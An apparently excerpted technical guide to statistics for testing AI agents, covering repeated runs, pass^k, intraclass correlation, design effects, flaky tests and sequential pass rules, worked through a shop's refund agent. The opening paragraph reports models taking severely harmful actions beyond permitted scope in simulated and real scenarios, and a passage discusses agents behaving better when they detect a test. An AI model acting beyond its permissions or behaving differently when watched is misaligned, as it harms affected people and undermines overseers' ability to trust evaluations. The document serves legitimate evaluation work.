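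The measured improvement also depends on the scenario. Anthropic built a simulated challenge that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Opus 5 attempted delivery in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The two tests count different actions, so neither measures the models' general rate of misconduct. In Anthropic's test, the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. AISI advises evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said this while attacking a real person.

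Testers can measure how awareness of being tested affects the agent by varying the clues that a run is a test. The shop could continue the same recorded run 200 times with a customer called "Test User" and order number 0001, and 200 times with a realistic name and number. If the agent overpays less often with the obvious clues, its ordinary test results probably understate how often it overpays. If the rates match, the agent may still have recognised both versions as tests, so the shop should also compare these rates with the overpayment rate in its live records.

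## Measuring variation with repeated runs

When engineers resampled the refund agent's faulty run, the agent overpaid in 72 of 200 continuations. Another 200 would probably give a slightly different count. Testers need to know how large such differences usually are before they can say one version of an agent is better than another.

This applies equally to the shop's other requirement, that the agent resolves customers' requests correctly. If it succeeds in c of n independent runs from one starting state, its estimated success rate is p = c/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

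SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 70 successes in 100 runs, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 70%, from about 61% to 79%. Four times as many runs would halve the interval's width. The formula is unreliable for very rare failures, which need a different method.

### At least one success, or all of them

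Two measures describe several attempts at one task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a state with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At a success rate of 70%, pass@3 is 97.3% and pass^3 is 34.3%.

pass@k helps a team decide whether to pay for several attempts and keep a good one. This makes sense for a coding agent if automatic tests can reject bad programs before anyone uses them. The refund agent's first attempt already moves money, so the shop should look at pass^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same kind of request correctly every time.

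Keeping the best attempt is safe only if the check catches every kind of bad result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. In their main experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. A team that picked the highest-scoring run without an audit would probably have picked one that broke the rules.

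Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n runs with c successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Seven successes in ten runs give a pass^3 of 35/120, or 29%, and a pass@3 of 119/120, or 99%. For a set of tasks, testers calculate each metric for every task and then average the results across tasks.

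Cubing the observed 70% gives a biased estimate. If the true rate is 70%, cubing the rate observed in each set of ten runs gives 38.6% on average, instead of the correct 34.3%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the same shortcut makes estimates of pass@k too low.

### The 60,000-trajectory study

Many published agent scores come from a single run of each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines how much these scores depend on luck by repeatedly running agents on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. The agents used Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding) and Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature and at zero.

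That makes 12 configurations, and each ran the benchmark's 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 trajectories in total. A round is one run of all 500 tasks. The table gives the average score over ten rounds, with the standard deviation between rounds in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
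| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. With Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, a single run could have scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%.

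Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. The apparent increases may be due to chance, since a standard deviation from ten rounds is uncertain by about a quarter. But the variation clearly persists, for the numerical reasons explained earlier. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

Runs usually diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change the Paginator class in Django, a web framework, so that programs could loop through its pages. In two runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. From token 94, it planned to search for the class in one run and to check Django's source code in the other. In the first run, it then searched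 a single file, inserted the new code where it broke the file's syntax, and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place for the code, and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the early difference in wording. That is plausible, but two runs aren't enough to prove it, because later near-ties could also have affected the outcomes. Resampling many times from token 94 with each wording would show whether the wording changed the chance of success.

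### How many rounds a comparison needs

Suppose two agents each complete n rounds, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

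Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the study, detecting a 2-point gain takes 2 × 2.1² = 8.8, or about 9 rounds per agent. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 2 × 4.2² = 35.3, or 36 rounds. Each agent runs all 500 tasks once per round, so comparing two agents takes 9,000 runs for a 2-point gain and 36,000 for a 1-point gain.

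Two identical agents tested for only one round each would differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time. Many claimed improvements are no larger than 2 points.

These sample sizes apply to a comparison on those 500 tasks. The standard deviations come from repeating the same tasks, so they measure variation between runs but not variation from the choice of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, respectively. Repeating runs reduces only prediction noise.

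### Measurements of newer agents

The 60,000-trajectory study used models from 2025 and scaffolds that kept the whole conversation in the prompt and never compacted it. Compaction can itself add variation. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that ten summaries of the same context differed in length and content, and that they differed more when the context was longer.

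Measurements from autumn 2026 vary widely. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent named Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never. Its pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88.0%, so retries would barely help this agent.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran nine configurations three times each on 65 tasks. Depending on the configuration, between 23% and 51% of tasks scored zero in some runs and above zero in others. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point for GLM in one scaffold and 5.9 points in another. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but a gap that large suggests that the scaffold affects stability as well as the score.

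Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made 52 runs for each of six combinations of agent and model. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences between agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Small gaps between leading models can also fall within the variation between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), in which agents extend a web application over ten requests, does not rank Fable 5 (0.694) above Kimi K3 (0.684) for this reason.

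Some evidence suggests that consistency is improving slowly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy had risen much faster than a combined measure of reliability, which includes consistency between runs. The shop can measure its own standard deviation with a pilot test, and shouldn't borrow one from any of these studies.

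### Variation within and between states

An average success rate doesn't show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in certain states. Suppose the refund agent always succeeds in half of its starting states and succeeds 40% of the time in the rest. Its average is 70%. Three runs from the same state all succeed with probability

pass^3 = (1³ + 0.4³) / 2 = 53%

If every state had a 70% success rate, pass^3 would be 0.7³, or 34%. Differences between states lower pass@3 from 97% to 89% because retries help less when failures keep happening in the same states.

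The shop has to decide which kind of repetition matters. The chance that all three requests go well is 53% if one customer makes the same request three times from the same state, but 34% if three randomly chosen customers each write once, because each brings a new state.

Published results show the same pattern. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on retail tasks, it succeeded in about 61% of runs, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its success rate had been the same on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%.

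Statisticians divide the variance of a single result into two parts. The within-state part is the average of p(1 − p) over the states, and the between-state part is the variance of the success rates themselves. In the refund example,

within = (1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.12

between = ((1 − 0.7)² + (0.4 − 0.7)²) / 2 = 0.09

The total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. More runs from the same states reduce the first part's effect on the average, but reducing the second part's effect requires more states.

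Another reason not to lower the temperature just to make scores steadier is that doing so can increase the variance between questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model either always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the same questions does not reduce it.

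### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, is the between-state share of the total variance:

ρ = between / (between + within)

For the refund agent, the ICC is 0.09 / 0.21, or 0.43. An ICC of 0 means that all states have the same success rate. An ICC of 1 means that each state always gives the same result, so a second run from the same state adds no information.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied the ICC to agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran agents 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 questions, which require reasoning and tools, and on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 across GAIA's difficulty levels and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES.

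They describe an ICC below 0.5 as poor reliability, but a low value doesn't always mean that an agent is erratic. Here are their results for the hardest GAIA questions, with the within-question variance calculated from their other figures:

| Model, with web search | Accuracy | Between questions | Within questions | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.304 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.629 |

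GPT-5's results on the same question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed almost every time, which left little difference between questions. Testers should therefore report the within-state variance alongside the ICC, as the paper recommends.

The ICC also comes out too high when there are few runs per question. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, it was 0.428 with two runs and 0.304 with 64. This happens because the paper's formula counts random variation in the observed question averages as a difference between questions. The variance this adds equals the within-question variance divided by the number of runs. *Business Arena* (2026) uses a standard formula that subtracts it.

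ICCs from different studies are comparable only if the studies group runs in the same way. *Business Arena* reports an ICC of 0.626, but it groups runs by model, so a high value means the models differ. Even with similar grouping, the share of variance that comes from repeated runs differs between agents. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, and differences between attempts at the same task made up 34% of the variance. On all nine measures in *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, repeated trials of the same scenario varied more than the scenarios did.

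### The design effect

When runs come in groups, such as ten from each memory history, the total number of runs overstates the evidence. The design effect measures by how much. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965, where people from the same area tend to give similar answers. With m runs from each group,

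design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry about the same information. Suppose the shop makes 10 runs from each of 30 memory histories, and the ICC is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 runs carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. At a 70% success rate, the 95% margin of error is 12 points instead of the 5 that the simple formula gives.

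The shop can get more from 300 runs by spreading them over more histories:

| Histories | Runs from each | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 3 | 150 |
| 150 | 2 | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 |

With 30 histories, even an unlimited number of runs would estimate the average only as precisely as 60 independent runs. For a fixed total number of runs, one run per history gives the most precise average, but testers need at least two per history to separate variation within a history from variation between histories.

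Building a history may cost much more than a run. If it costs r times as much, the most efficient number of runs per history is about √(r × (1 − ρ) / ρ), where ρ is the ICC. For example, if the ICC is 0.5 and a history costs nine times as much as a run, the formula gives three runs per history.

A small ICC still matters when clusters are large. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a store that an agent writes for itself, 360 runs covered 36 facts, with ten runs per fact. The ICC was 0.077, but the design effect was 1.69, which raised the number of runs needed in each group of a planned comparison from 97 to 164.

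This correction is easy to forget. One formula in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper treats every run as independent, and for GPT-5's 3,200 runs on FRAMES it would give a margin of error of 1.5 points. The paper's results table gives 8.5, which matches a calculation from the averages for the 50 questions. The shop can do the same by calculating the success rate for each history, then dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of histories. This method doesn't require the ICC.

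The design effect works well for averages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that it corrects only a variance, so testers who put the reduced number of runs into an exact probability formula, as they might for rare failures, get an approximate result.

Testers should also vary memories and tasks together, because a memory that helps with one task may be useless for another. Testing many memories on a single task would miss this. In an exploratory analysis of how useful memories were to an agent, *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) attributes 55% of the variance in usefulness to the separate effects of memory and task and 32% to their combination.

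### Comparing two versions of an agent

Suppose the shop revises its agent's prompt. The success rate rises from 40% to 50% in the difficult half of the histories and stays at 100% in the easy half, so the average rises from 70% to 75%. To detect this gain, testers could give each version its own random sample of 100 histories and make ten runs from each. The difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of 4.2 points, so testers could not reliably distinguish a 5-point gain from chance variation, such as one version getting more of the difficult histories.

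In a paired comparison, both versions start from the same histories, and testers calculate the difference for each one:

d = new version's success rate − old version's success rate

The estimated gain is the average of d, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n, where n is the number of histories. Difficult histories lower both rates, so most of the variation between histories cancels in d. In this example the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the 5-point gain is about three times the standard error.

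Miller gives a formula for the number of histories needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ,

n = 2.8² × (V + W_A/m + W_B/m) / Δ²

Here V is the variance of the true differences between the versions, W_A and W_B are their within-state variances, and m is the number of runs per history. The refund example has V = 0.0025, W_A = 0.12 and W_B = 0.125, so with ten runs per history the shop needs 85 histories. Without pairing, it would need about 555 for each version.

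Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the design effect to the differences instead of the scores. In the refund example, the ICC of the differences is only about 0.01, so ten pairs of runs from each of 100 histories give about as much precision as 917 independent pairs. Wang reports a similar benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, a difference between two typical models that solve about half the problems has to reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over many answers together lower it to between 2 and 4.

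If each version makes only one run per history, testers can use McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where the versions disagree. Suppose that out of 200 histories, only the old version succeeds in 12 and only the new version in 28. The test statistic is

(|12 − 28| − 1)² / (12 + 28) = 5.6

This is above 3.84, the 5% significance threshold. The test treats its inputs as independent, which several runs of the same history are not, so testers with repeated runs can instead resample whole histories at random, thousands of times, and see how much the average difference changes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the number of successes on each task with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can detect an improvement from one success in three to two.

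Both versions should run side by side, because pairing doesn't protect the comparison from updates to a hosted model. *Contain, Conform, Compare* ran the unchanged agent in the same job queue as every new version. On 128 tasks with four runs each, the unchanged agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another.

The shop can check the procedure by comparing the old version with itself. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes a group of agents that suggest diagnoses for rare diseases, includes an accidental test of this kind. The researchers removed agents that run after the diagnoses are ranked and so can't affect the ranking. Across 624 patients, the share whose correct diagnosis came first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, because the ranking agent had drawn new random numbers. A reader who didn't know the order of the steps could have concluded that one of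 the removed agents was making the diagnoses worse.

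## Choosing the number of runs and the pass rule

Repeated runs let the shop estimate how often its refund agent fails, but the shop still has to decide whether to release the agent. A pass rule, fixed before testing, turns the results of the runs into a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Software engineers already use simple pass rules for flaky tests. Their experience shows how many runs it takes to notice a rare failure, and what happens when a rule lets a test pass despite some failures.

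### What reruns reveal about flaky tests

Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues ran 876,186 tests 400 times each and found 7,571 that both passed and failed (*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, 2021). Of these, 59% depended on the order in which the tests ran, and 28% failed because of the machines running them, for example when a package did not install. They examined 100 of the remaining tests by hand and attributed 42 to network problems and 37 to randomness.

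If a test fails with probability f on each run, the chance that n runs expose it as flaky is

1 − (1 − f)^n − f^n

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every run passes and that every run fails. By this formula, the typical flaky test that did not depend on test order needed 170 runs for a 95% chance of exposure, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.7%. The true number of runs needed is probably higher, because the data leave out tests that never failed in 400 runs, and the team was still finding new flaky tests at almost the same rate after 150 runs.

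Ordinary reruns are unlikely to expose very rare failures. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, but less than a 10% chance of exposing one that occurs once in 10,000. It recommends a few reruns for each code change, more every night and the most before a release. The shop could follow the same schedule. Its agent overpays in 8% of runs when its notes contain a stale approval, so 20 such runs after each prompt change would have an 81% chance of catching at least one overpayment.

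Clean reruns on one machine may also be weak evidence of how a test will behave on another. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, took 137 tests that Gruber and colleagues had found to be flaky and ran each 200 times on new hardware, with the processor and memory under heavy load for half the runs. Fewer than half of the tests showed any flakiness. One test checked that a one-second pause was accurate to within 10 milliseconds. It passed all 100 runs on an idle machine and failed 6 of 100 on a busy one.

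*FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Uber uses to repair flaky tests. The system runs a test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, asks an LLM for a fix, and sends the fix to developers only if another 1,000 runs all pass. Even under this rule, a useless fix would pass 37% of the time if the test originally failed an average of once in 1,000 runs.

### Scoring how flaky a test is

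Facebook engineers concluded that all real tests are flaky to some extent, so they measure how flaky each one is. Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) describes a score with two parameters. One is the probability b of a bad state, in which the test fails because of the code or an outside service. The other is the probability f that the test fails in a good state, which is the flakiness score. If engineers retry a failed test once, three results are possible:

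| First run | Retry | Probability | Example with 1,000 code versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | None | (1 − b)(1 − f) | 940 |
| Fail | Pass | (1 − b) × f × (1 − f) | 47 |
| Fail | Fail | b + (1 − b) × f² | 13 |

Dividing the second row by the first gives f = 47/940, or 5%. At that rate, flakiness explains only two or three of the 13 double failures, and the rest probably come from real faults. Facebook's system uses Bayesian inference, which also shows how uncertain the score is. It needs no extra runs because it uses results from engineers' normal work.

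The model assumes that a pass shows the code is sound and a failure is only a reason to try again. Facebook observed that its engineers work this way but had no good theoretical explanation for it. The assumption doesn't suit agents, because if the refund agent overpays and then asks for approval on the retry, the score would count the overpayment as noise. The model also assumes that a bad state makes the test fail every time, but a stale approval makes the agent fail in only 8% of runs.

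Facebook's engineers also compare each test with the simplest possible test in the same framework, whose failures must come from the framework itself. Flakiness from this source was well below 1% for unit tests, which check small pieces of code, but reached 10% in some frameworks that test whole applications. The shop could similarly use its test environment to run a short script that always handles refunds correctly. Any failures would come from the environment or the grader.

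### Choosing bounds for noisy measurements

Machine-learning tests often check that a number, such as a model's accuracy, is above or below a bound. In *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020) studied 75 fixes for flaky tests in such projects. In 45 cases the cause was randomness in the algorithm itself, and the most common fix was to change the bound. Their tool, FLASH, reruns a test with new seeds and records the number each time, until a statistical check indicates that it has collected enough values to represent their distribution. It found 11 previously unknown flaky tests in 20 projects, and developers confirmed 10 of them.

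FLASH finds badly chosen bounds, and a later tool, *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021), chooses new ones. In one example, a test required the distance between random samples and the distribution they should follow to be below 0.1, and it failed in 17 of 500 runs. FLEX uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to fit a curve to the largest distances and estimate how often future runs would exceed a given bound. Setting the bound at the largest distance seen so far, 0.15, would not provide that estimate. From 100 runs, FLEX estimated that 99.9% of distances would be below 0.2. The researchers then collected a million samples, which agreed with the estimate, and the project's developers adopted the new bound.

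FLEX proposed fixes for 28 of 35 flaky tests, with new bounds for 19 and retries for the other nine. It assumes that the program is correct, so a new bound may allow for an existing bug. According to later work by Xia, Dutta and colleagues, developers who choose bounds by intuition also tend to make them too loose, to avoid false alarms. Careful statistical checks can remove most flakiness without removing randomness. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026), only 6 of 123 tests of probabilistic programs were flaky in practice, although most could have been in theory.

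The shop could use this method for measurements such as response time or the number of tool calls per request, but it should not set the refund limit this way. If engineers raised the limit to $150 because the agent sometimes pays $120 without approval, the test would become more stable but the shop would lose money.

### Retrying until a pass

Google lets engineers mark a test as flaky, so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, says this reduces false alarms, but warns that developers sometimes dismiss a failure as flaky and later discover that their code was at fault. Retrying is tempting because it often works. Parry (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Flaky Software Test Cases*, cites a study in which 47% of the failing builds that developers restarted by hand eventually passed without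 any changes.

Retries hide an agent's failures, as the earlier examples showed, but stricter rules based on three runs have problems too:

| Agent's true success rate | Passes if at least one of three runs succeeds | Passes if at least two succeed | Passes if all three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 97.3% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 97.0% |

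Three runs are too few to reliably separate good agents from mediocre ones under any pass rule. Requiring all three runs to succeed passes an agent that succeeds on 70% of runs about a third of the time, and rejects an agent that succeeds on 90% of runs more than a quarter of the time.

*Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* asks whether a test that passes only after several reruns gives the same assurance as one that always passes. For an agent it does not, so testers should record a failure followed by two successes as two passes out of three. They can discard and repeat a run if, for example, the test payment service was down, provided they decided beforehand which errors qualify and the agent couldn't have caused them.

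### The zero-failure plan

The simplest defensible rule is to make a fixed number of runs and pass the agent only if none fails. If the agent fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. To claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, testers need enough runs that an agent failing 1% of the time would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

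n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The shop therefore needs 299 clean runs. The 95% describes the pass rule, not the agent, and means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. At 95%, the number of clean runs needed is about three divided by the failure rate being ruled out.

Under this plan, the shop would often reject good agents. An agent that fails in only 0.2% of runs, a fifth of the limit, has a 55% chance (0.998²⁹⁹) of completing 299 runs without a failure, so the shop would reject it 45% of the time.

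Allowing some failures helps, but it takes more runs. If the plan allows one failure, the chance of passing is the chance of zero failures plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

At p = 1%, this first falls to 5% or less at 473 runs. A plan that allows three failures needs 773 runs. Plotting the chance of passing against the agent's true failure rate gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. Here are some points on the curves for these three plans:

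| True failure rate | 299 runs, no failures | 473 runs, up to one | 773 runs, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

All three plans give the same protection against an agent that fails 1% of the time, but the longer plans are much less likely to reject a good agent. Before choosing a plan, the shop should run a pilot test to estimate its agent's failure rate. If the rate is about 0.5%, even the 773-run plan will reject the agent more often than not, and improving the agent may be cheaper than testing it for longer.

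### Exact intervals

Testers can also calculate which failure rates are compatible with the results. Suppose the agent overpays in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. The usual formula for a one-sided 95% upper limit adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate. This gives 0.86%, so the agent appears to meet the 1% requirement.

That formula is unreliable with so few failures. With no failures, it gives a standard error of zero and an upper limit of 0%, however many runs the testers made. The exact binomial method, also called the Clopper–Pearson method, uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which two or fewer failures in 500 runs would have a 5% probability, which is 1.25%. Its lower limit is the rate at which two or more failures would have a 5% probability, which is 0.07%. The 1% requirement lies between these limits, so the evidence doesn't show whether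 the agent meets it.

This gives three possible verdicts. With 500 runs and a limit of 1%, the agent passes with zero or one failure, because the upper limit is then below 1%. It fails with ten or more, because the lower limit is then above 1%. Anything from two to nine is inconclusive. The shop should decide in advance what to do after an inconclusive result, and the safe default is not to release the agent.

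### Wald's sequential test

A fixed number of runs can be wasteful. If the agent fails five of its first ten runs, the remaining 289 are unnecessary. With Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the evaluator checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is strong enough to pass or fail the agent.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent resolves 95% of requests, which is good, or 85%, which is unacceptable, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each case. After each run, testers update the ratio of the probability of the results so far at an 85% success rate to their probability at a 95% success rate.

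- A success multiplies the ratio by 0.85 / 0.95 = 0.895.
- A failure multiplies it by 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.
- The agent passes when the ratio falls to 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19.
- It fails when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.895, so the agent passes after 27 successes in a row, when the ratio first falls below 1/19. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 3, so the agent fails if its first three runs fail, which raises the ratio to 27. It also fails if any three of its first six runs fail. One failure cancels out about ten successes, so an agent that fails once needs 37 successes to pass.

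On average, the test takes about 52 runs for an agent with a 95% success rate and 38 for one with an 85% rate. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 90. The test is slowest for agents between these two rates. At 91%, it takes about 71 runs on average and sometimes well over 90, so testers should set a maximum beforehand and call the result inconclusive if they reach it. A pass doesn't prove that the success rate is at least 95%. An agent at 90% passes roughly 40% of the time, because the shop set the error rates only for 95% and 85%.

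For the refund limit, the shop could compare failure rates of 0.2% and 1%. An agent with no failures then passes after 366 runs, compared with 299 under the zero-failure plan. But an agent that fails 0.2% of the time passes about 95% of the time instead of 55%. Testing that agent takes about 550 runs on average, while a fixed plan that gives it about the same chance of passing takes 913.

### Stopping when the results look good

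Wald's boundaries account for testers checking the results after every run, but the limits for a fixed plan do not. Suppose a team makes 299 runs under a plan that allows no failures, and sees one. It continues to 473 runs, where one failure is allowed. If it sees another, it continues to 628, where two are allowed, and then to 773, where three are. Each plan on its own passes an agent with a 1% failure rate at most 5% of the time. Stopping at the first plan that gives a pass raises this to 10.7%, because the agent has four chances to pass.

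Repeating the 299-run test after every failed attempt is worse, because an agent with a 1% failure rate then has a 22% chance of passing within five attempts. If the team edits the prompt between attempts without changing the failure rate, the chance is the same.

In the zero-failure plan, testers can stop and fail the agent at the first failure, because no later result could change the verdict. Rejecting a bad agent therefore usually takes few runs. Testers who stop this way shouldn't report the observed failure rate as an estimate, because stopping just after a failure tends to make the rate too high.

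### AgentAssay's verdicts and savings

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing framework, combines several of these methods. Testers set a required pass rate, and the software calculates a 95% confidence interval from the runs. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. The verdict is otherwise inconclusive. In one example, the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, but the agent passes after 200, when the interval's lower limit is just above 85%.

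The software normally uses the Wilson interval, which works well for ordinary success rates but is only approximate. With a one-sided 95% Wilson limit, 268 runs without a failure would be enough to conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, but an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass this test 6.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Bhardwaj uses the exact method for formal guarantees, and the shop should use it for the refund limit.

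The experiments covered five models and three settings (online shopping, customer support and programming). The 7,605 trials cost $227 in total. In one part, a sequential test took 22 runs where a fixed test took 100.

This is a best-case figure. The agents passed every run, so the sequential test always stopped at the same point, and the reported variation in its length is zero. The test takes longer for an agent that sometimes fails. With the paper's error rates of 5% and 10%, its formulas give an average of about 54 runs to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, whichever is the agent's true rate. (The paper's own example gives 52 and 34 runs, but the 34 doesn't follow from the formula.) A fixed-length test of one version needs about 100 runs, so the realistic saving is closer to half.

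The experiments also don't show that the sequential test detects a worse agent, because none of the agents got worse. This also limits the result for "behavioral fingerprints", which summarise each run's tool use, length, errors and cost. The paper reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes while pass-or-fail tests had none, but the pass rate hadn't changed, so those tests had nothing to detect. Without deliberately introduced faults, readers can't tell how many of the fingerprint detections would have mattered to a user. Bhardwaj says experiments with such faults are in preparation.

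The paper reports a saving of 100% for the full system, because the system analyses recorded runs and makes no new ones. This is useful for checking old records against a new rule, but it can't show whether a new version of the agent is worse, since nobody has run that version yet, as the paper acknowledges. If the hosted model and the environment haven't changed since the recordings were made, recordings of the old version can serve as the baseline in a comparison, which saves about half of the runs.

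### When runs are not independent

The calculations in this section assume that the runs are independent. Bhardwaj makes the same assumption and lists three ways it can fail: a provider may return cached replies, rate limits may affect the tools, or the model may change during the test. Bhardwaj's remedies include random ordering, short test periods, and varying the seed and temperature. Random ordering and short periods are sensible, but the temperature should stay at the setting used in service.

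Shared memory is a more serious problem for an agent that keeps notes. Suppose the shop makes ten runs from each of 30 memory histories and all 300 are clean. If the runs were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above 1.0%. But suppose all runs from a history behave alike, so that a bad history fails every time and a good one never does. The shop then has 30 pieces of evidence, and the rate of bad histories it can rule out is

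1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

The shop would need 299 histories to show that fewer than 1% of histories are bad. Most agents fall between these extremes. The design effect measures where an agent falls, but it is only approximate for rare failures. Making one run from each of 299 randomly chosen histories avoids this approximation.

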